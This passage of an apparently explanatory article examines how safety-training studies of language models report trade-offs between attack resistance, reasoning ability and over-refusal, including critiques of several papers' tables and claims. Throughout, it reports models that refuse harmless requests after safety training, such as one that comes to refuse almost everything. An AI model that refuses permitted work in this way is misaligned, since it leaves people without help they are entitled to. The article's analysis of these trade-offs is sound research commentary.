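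The choice of reference model matters for STAR-1 too. The smallest model trained on STAR-1 has a reasoning average 1.2 points below that of its base model but 26.9 points above that of the ordinary Instruct model of the same size. Wang and colleagues plot the change from both models, so readers can choose the comparison they need.

### Metrics with no fixed good direction

For some metrics, no single arrow in the header can be right. The most common example is refusal rate, which should be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models of five sizes on 15,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model fully refused before and after training. The gap is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts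 minus the rate on safe ones.

| Model size | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| 7B | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| 8B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| 14B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| 32B | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 21.7 → 62.2 |

Refusals rose at every size, so an overall refusal rate would get five upward arrows. But the three larger models became much better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, and the two smaller ones became worse. The 7-billion-parameter model now refuses almost everything. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 8.4% to 88.8%. Their text also says lower is better for compliance with safe prompts, but their table correctly marks it with an upward arrow. Partial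 refusals get a dash, which is sensible because it's unclear whether more of them would be good.

The gap in the last column is Youden's J, usually written as a number between −1 and 1. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used J to compare 19 models on biology prompts of varying risk. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Unlike a higher refusal rate, a higher J is always an improvement, provided the researchers have correctly decided which prompts a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that refusing risky biology questions may mainly hinder legitimate research.

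Reporting the two kinds of refusal separately also works. *RISA* (2026), a method for adjusting refusals while a model is in use, has one metric for over-refusal (lower is better) and one for correct refusals (higher is better). *RefusalBench* (2025) gives the rates of false and missed refusals on questions that a model should answer only if the supplied documents allow it. GPT-4o's rates are 62.8% false and 4.3% missed, while o4-mini's are 17.8% and 21.5%.

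Neither longer nor shorter answers are always better, either. Shorter answers that are just as accurate save computation, but a model can also write less because it has stopped working through problems. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" If a model trained on it gave shorter answers to maths problems, that would probably be a warning sign. A table that reports answer length should therefore also include accuracy on the same questions.

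Researchers also report how far training moved a model from the initial model, often as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's responses, where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained and initial models assign to a response. A divergence of zero means that training left these probabilities unchanged, so the model kept its faults as well as its abilities.

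In the ThinkSafe paper, Lee and colleagues prove that if a safety filter accepts a share α of the initial model's responses to a prompt, a model whose responses always pass must diverge from the initial model by at least −log α on that prompt. The minimum is 2.3 for a harmful prompt with α = 0.1 and 0.01 for a harmless prompt with α = 0.99. A larger divergence may therefore be necessary on harmful prompts but is usually unwelcome on harmless ones, so neither a higher nor a lower average over both is necessarily better. They also note that the divergence alone doesn't determine how well the model performs.

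### A clearer notation

A better notation would show the size of a change separately from whether it is good and whether it could be due to chance. Charts of hospital performance in England already do this. NHS England's charting tool, *Structured query language (SQL) for statistical process control*, lets the user set the direction of improvement to up, down or neither. NHS England (2026) prints the direction of improvement on every page of charts in the technical annex to its quality strategy.

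*My Example Report*, an unofficial sample of such charts, uses the letters H and L to show whether the latest value is unusually high or low. Separate icons show whether that is improving, concerning or neutral, and another icon marks variation that could be chance. The NHS guide *Making data count The Essentials* uses blue for improvement and orange for concern, which colour-blind readers can usually tell apart more easily than red and green.

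We can apply the same approach to the invented table, assuming each of the three tests has 500 questions. The ± figures are 95% intervals from the unpaired formula, so they would probably be narrower with paired results.

| Score, and change from the base model in points (invented data) | Maths accuracy (higher is better) | Attack success rate (lower is better) | Over-refusal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
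| Base model | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Method A | 58% (−2 ± 6), unclear | 20% (−20 ± 6), better | 9% (+4 ± 3), worse |
| Method B | 52% (−8 ± 6), worse | 8% (−32 ± 5), better | 25% (+20 ± 4), worse |

The signs now show only which way each score moved, and the words show whether the move was good. Method A's change in maths accuracy is marked "unclear" because the interval runs from a loss of eight points to a gain of four, which does not show that accuracy stayed the same. The words also remain readable when the table is printed in black and white or copied into another document, whereas colours may be lost.

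For a metric such as answer length, the author can write "no fixed direction" in the header instead of "better" or "worse". If earlier training had already changed the base model's scores, as in Safety Tax, the table should have another row for the model before that training. The header should still name the model that the changes are measured from.

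## How can a method be judged that improves one metric and worsens another?

In the invented table, both methods lower the attack success rate, but they also reduce maths accuracy and make the model refuse more harmless requests. Authors often handle such conflicts by adding a column for the average. The table below reverses the sign of the changes in attack success and over-refusal, so a positive change is always an improvement.

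| Change from the base model, in points (invented data) | Maths accuracy | Attacks resisted | Harmless requests answered | Mean of first two | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −2 | +20 | −4 | +9.0 | +4.7 |
| Method B | −8 | +32 | −20 | +12.0 | +1.3 |

B has the higher average over the first two metrics, but A has the higher average over all three. Adding a second attack benchmark with the same changes as the first would put B ahead again, by 9.0 to 8.5. An average column therefore reflects a choice of metrics and weights, even if the author made it without thinking. Leaving out a metric gives it a weight of zero, and averaging four maths benchmarks with one safety benchmark gives maths four times the weight of safety.

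The choice of units also affects how much each metric counts in an average. The average headroom-normalised change over all three metrics is −12% for A and −113% for B, mostly because of over-refusal, so both methods look worse than the base model.

### Explicit weights

An author who wants a single score can at least print the weights:

V = w₁ × (change in accuracy) + w₂ × (change in attacks resisted) + w₃ × (change in harmless requests answered)

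If w₁ and w₃ are both 1, B scores higher than A whenever w₂ is above 1.83. Readers who disagree with the weights can use their own if the table also gives the separate scores.

Choosing how much weight to give each metric is easier for a particular use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. Replacing A with B would prevent 1.2 harmful answers and cause about 1,600 more refusals of harmless requests. Even ignoring the lost maths accuracy, B is the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 1,300 needless refusals. That could be true of instructions for a weapon but probably not of a rude joke.

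People disagree about such values, however, and developers may not know how many requests will be harmful. Over-refusal tests also tend to use harmless requests that sound dangerous, so models would probably refuse harmless requests less often in ordinary use. Fixed weights also assume that each lost point matters equally, but a fall in accuracy from 60% to 52% may be tolerable even if a further fall to 44% would make the model useless.

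### Pareto dominance

One method dominates another if it is better on at least one metric and worse on none. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. *SAHOO* (2026) applies this idea to capability and alignment and treats dominated points as suboptimal trade-offs.

This rule needs no weights, but it often cannot rank the methods. In the invented table, neither method dominates the other or the base model. A model that refused everything would also be on the frontier, unless another model also resisted every attack.

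With more metrics, noise makes it harder to show that one method is better than another on all of them. A method with a 90% chance of outscoring its rival on each of six independent tests will outscore it on all six only 53% of the time.

### A limit on tolerated loss

Another rule is to exclude any method that scores worse than the base model by more than a fixed amount ε on any non-target metric, then choose the remaining method with the best score on the target metric. When higher is better, a method must satisfy s ≥ s₀ − ε on each non-target metric, where s is its score and s₀ is the base model's score.

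If the limits are 3 points of accuracy and 5 of over-refusal, only A qualifies. If they are 10 and 20 points, both qualify and B is better on attack success. Authors should set the limits before seeing the results. Otherwise they can choose limits that favour their own method.

Limits suit requirements that must not be traded for gains on another metric. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that safety and legal constraints may override helpfulness instead of competing with it. For example, if a developer accepts no attack success rate above 10%, only B qualifies, however useful A is.

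The cut-off is always somewhat arbitrary, because a loss of 2.9 points passes a three-point limit and a loss of 3.1 points fails. Showing that a loss is within the limit also takes a large test. With 500 questions, A's true loss of accuracy could be as large as eight points, so A might well exceed a three-point limit. The test would need about 19,000 questions, by the unpaired formula, for the 95% interval around a two-point loss to stay within that limit.

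### Comparison at a matched level

Methods A and B may differ only in how far their training went. To check this, researchers can measure each method at several strengths, for example at different checkpoints or values of β, and plot accuracy against attack success rate. They can then compare the methods' accuracy at the same attack success rate, interpolating between measured points if necessary.

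Suppose an earlier checkpoint of B has an attack success rate of 20%, the same as A's, with 59% accuracy and 6% over-refusal. This checkpoint dominates A. B would then be the better method for a developer who accepts a 20% attack success rate, even though the side effects of its final checkpoint seemed too large.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) makes this kind of plot for SFT and DPO, with six checkpoints from each run. It plots progress on a target value against a measure of side effects on the whole system of values. The two methods' checkpoints occupied distinct regions of the plot, and in such cases there may be no level at which to match them. The curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on the level chosen. Matching one metric doesn't match the others, so two models with equal attack success can differ in both accuracy and over-refusal.

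### The alignment tax

Researchers often call the general ability a model loses in alignment training an "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits the first study of it to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021). *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) for the term.

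*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score on a set of general tests before alignment minus the score afterwards. This is the delta with its sign reversed, so A's tax on maths is two points and B's is eight. The tax therefore depends on which tests and which starting model are used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the tax measure different things. It concludes that researchers should measure safety and ability together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

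### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training harms reasoning because the examples come from other models and don't resemble the trained model's own writing, so they had the model rewrite each example before training on it. If a rewritten part was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original.

Most of their experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the reasoning model in the Safety Tax study. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests of science, maths and general knowledge. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails, a separate test.

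| Training data | Reasoning ↑ | Safety ↑ | BeaverTails ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

R1-ACT provides an almost perfectly matched comparison. The two versions score the same on all three safety tests and differ by 0.1 points on BeaverTails, but the version with rewritten data scores 21.2 points higher on reasoning. Rewriting the data therefore reduces the reasoning tax from 36.7 points to 15.5.

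The headline gain of 30.2 points, on DirectRefusal, comes with a 3.2-point drop in safety, mostly because 19 more of the 250 prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, get an unsafe response. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off, but neither version is better on both metrics.

The original and rewritten versions share underlying examples and training settings. If the rewritten examples are about as long as the originals, rewriting adds roughly an eighth to the computation. If they are longer, the model also trains on more tokens, and longer reasoning in the examples could explain part of the gain.

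Some of the tax may also come from how the model was tested. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scores 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the harness allowed only 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Rewriting the data may partly have taught the model to finish its answers.

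Two further results fit the explanation but leave the cause uncertain. As the team used more of the original DirectRefusal data, the model's responses resembled the base model's less, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. In a second experiment, replacing 600 original examples with rewritten versions raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two runs on 600 original examples appear to be the same condition, but their accuracy differs by almost 13 percentage points.

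The team also tried QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. With the rewritten DirectRefusal data, reasoning rose to 59.2% and safety to 98.7%, both above the base model, which would mean no tax on average. But with the original data, all three safety scores are identical to the base model's, so that run may have changed almost nothing. Without a working baseline, we can't tell whether the rewriting or the gentler training prevented the loss.

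The comparison of original and rewritten data does not include over-refusal. The paper's results with different amounts of STAR-1 data show that two models can score almost the same on safety and still differ greatly in usefulness. Ten examples give almost the same safety score as 1,000 (98.2% and 98.4%), but the model answers only 30.2% of harmless requests with ten examples, compared with 49.2% with 1,000.

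### Reinforcement learning instead of SFT

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can make reasoning models safer without the losses that SFT causes. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B with SFT on several safety datasets, and with reinforcement learning on the prompts from STAR-1. A reward model scored each response.

The two safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. AttaQ uses a reward model to score responses to adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses risky requests. The reasoning columns are calculated from the published scores on four tests, weighted equally.

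| Training | AttaQ, R1-Distill | AIR-Bench, R1-Distill | Reasoning, R1-Distill | AttaQ, Qwen3 | AIR-Bench, Qwen3 | Reasoning, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
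| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

On R1-Distill, reinforcement learning has the best score on both safety tests and all four reasoning tests, so it dominates every other row. On Qwen3, it does not strictly dominate the base model because it scores 1.2 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a difference of about two questions and could easily be chance. Its largest reasoning gain on R1-Distill, 3.2 points on AIME 2024, is about one problem and could also easily be chance.

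These results support the claim that reinforcement learning improved safety with no measurable loss of reasoning, but not a general claim that SFT reduces reasoning. SFT on STAR-1 showed no average loss on either model, and the losses occurred with the other two datasets.

Jia and colleagues use STAR-1's prompts for both methods, which they say isolates the effect of the training method. But SFT learns from DeepSeek-R1's answers, while reinforcement learning depends on a reward model that others trained on separate preference data. The paper doesn't match the methods on compute either. The team also ran SFT in OpenRLHF, where Limozin and colleagues found bugs that weakened other baselines, though the bugs wouldn't matter if the team used an unaffected version.

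The safety lead over STAR-1 is hard to interpret without a test of over-refusal. The lead is largest on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, so a model that refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, would show the same gain.

The results for STAR-1 also differ between the two studies. SFT on it lowered reasoning scores by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment but did not lower them on average in Jia and colleagues'. Both teams trained for five epochs, but they used different base models, and Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and a much tighter limit on answer length. The drop in reasoning from training on the same dataset can therefore vary with the setup.

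### Choosing preference pairs

Kim and colleagues propose BALIGN, which selects preference pairs that should teach a model human preferences without damaging its other abilities. It favours pairs whose two responses have similar lengths and similar probabilities per token under the initial model. It also favours pairs whose wording differs from that of general-ability tests.

The team used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate sets of about 43,000 pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Loss" in the table is the fall in average accuracy on five general benchmarks. "Gain" is the rise in the share of test pairs where the model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are for Llama and in percentage points.

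| Preference data | Loss, helpfulness ↓ | Gain, helpfulness ↑ | Loss, harmlessness ↓ | Gain, harmlessness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 10.53 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

BALIGN dominates training on all the pairs, but the two methods differ in both which pairs they use and how many. Training on all the pairs used 20 times as much data for the same three epochs, so it took about 20 times as much compute. Judging by the random subset, training less accounts for 73% of the reduction in loss for helpfulness and 97% for harmlessness.

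BALIGN also dominates the random subset, in both columns here and in both of the Qwen experiments. Its advantage for harmlessness on Llama comes almost entirely from a larger gain (10.8 points compared with 7.0) rather than a smaller tax. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the choice of pairs affects the tax. The team divided a dataset into five equal parts according to the difference in probability between the two responses. Training on the part scored as safest produced a tax of 0.08 points and a gain of 3.33, while training on the riskiest part produced a tax of 3.48 and a gain of 1.75.

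Kim and colleagues say they aim to maximise gain minus loss, which weights the two equally. Selective DPO, an earlier selection method, improves helpfulness more than BALIGN does, but it would be the better choice for Llama only if a point of helpfulness were worth more than 4.2 points of general ability.

They also varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 to draw trade-off curves, and report that BALIGN does better than the baselines across this range. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single setting. But they tuned BALIGN on held-out questions from the same general benchmarks, which may have given it an advantage over the random subset.

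The gain is measured from the probabilities the model assigns to responses, not from what it writes. Before this training, Llama assigned a higher probability to the more harmless response in only 45% of pairs, which is below chance, although its developer had already trained it to be safe. The metric adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, so shorter responses tend to score higher. Kim and colleagues have shown that careful selection improves this measure with little loss of general ability, but they have not shown that the resulting model gives safer answers.

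### Losses that an average hides

An average over one benchmark can hide a trade-off too. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong after, and call the opposite change backward transfer. The usual delta is the share of questions showing backward transfer minus the share forgotten.

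In the earlier 30-question example, forgetting would be 3% if training broke one answer and 13% if it broke four, even though the delta is the same in both cases. The difference matters if users depend on particular facts, because learning a new fact doesn't make up for losing one they need.

On multiple-choice tests, some answers change because the model guessed. If a and a′ are the accuracies before and after training on questions with k options, the forgetting expected from guessing alone is

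F_chance = (1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed share. In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The paper reports a corrected figure of about 6%, but its formula gives 8%. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, so it does not cover a model that usually knows the answer but sometimes makes a mistake.

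Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, but it varied widely between subjects. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it was 3.7% on common sense and 4.6% on logic, compared with about 15% on both "culture" and "knowledge". These labels are broader than the tests. For example, "culture" consists of two tasks, about sports and film recommendations. Some of the measured forgetting may also be a failure to answer in the required format, which the team tried to reduce by using a second language model to extract answers.

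The study compares released models whose training data and compute differ, so it can show what happened to each model but not which training method caused less forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always preserves more, though it doesn't refute Jia and colleagues, who started both methods from the same model and trained for safety.

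They also tested model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training. Earlier work had proposed merging as a remedy for the alignment tax, but it did not reliably reduce forgetting in their tests. One merged model repeated words or phrases and usually failed to reach an answer.

Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in models trained on small reasoning datasets, including the s1.1 family. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, training s1.1-7B on about 1,000 safety examples lowered its reasoning accuracy by 17 to 39 points, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small loss in accuracy. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Harmon and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, over six times Xie and colleagues' limit.
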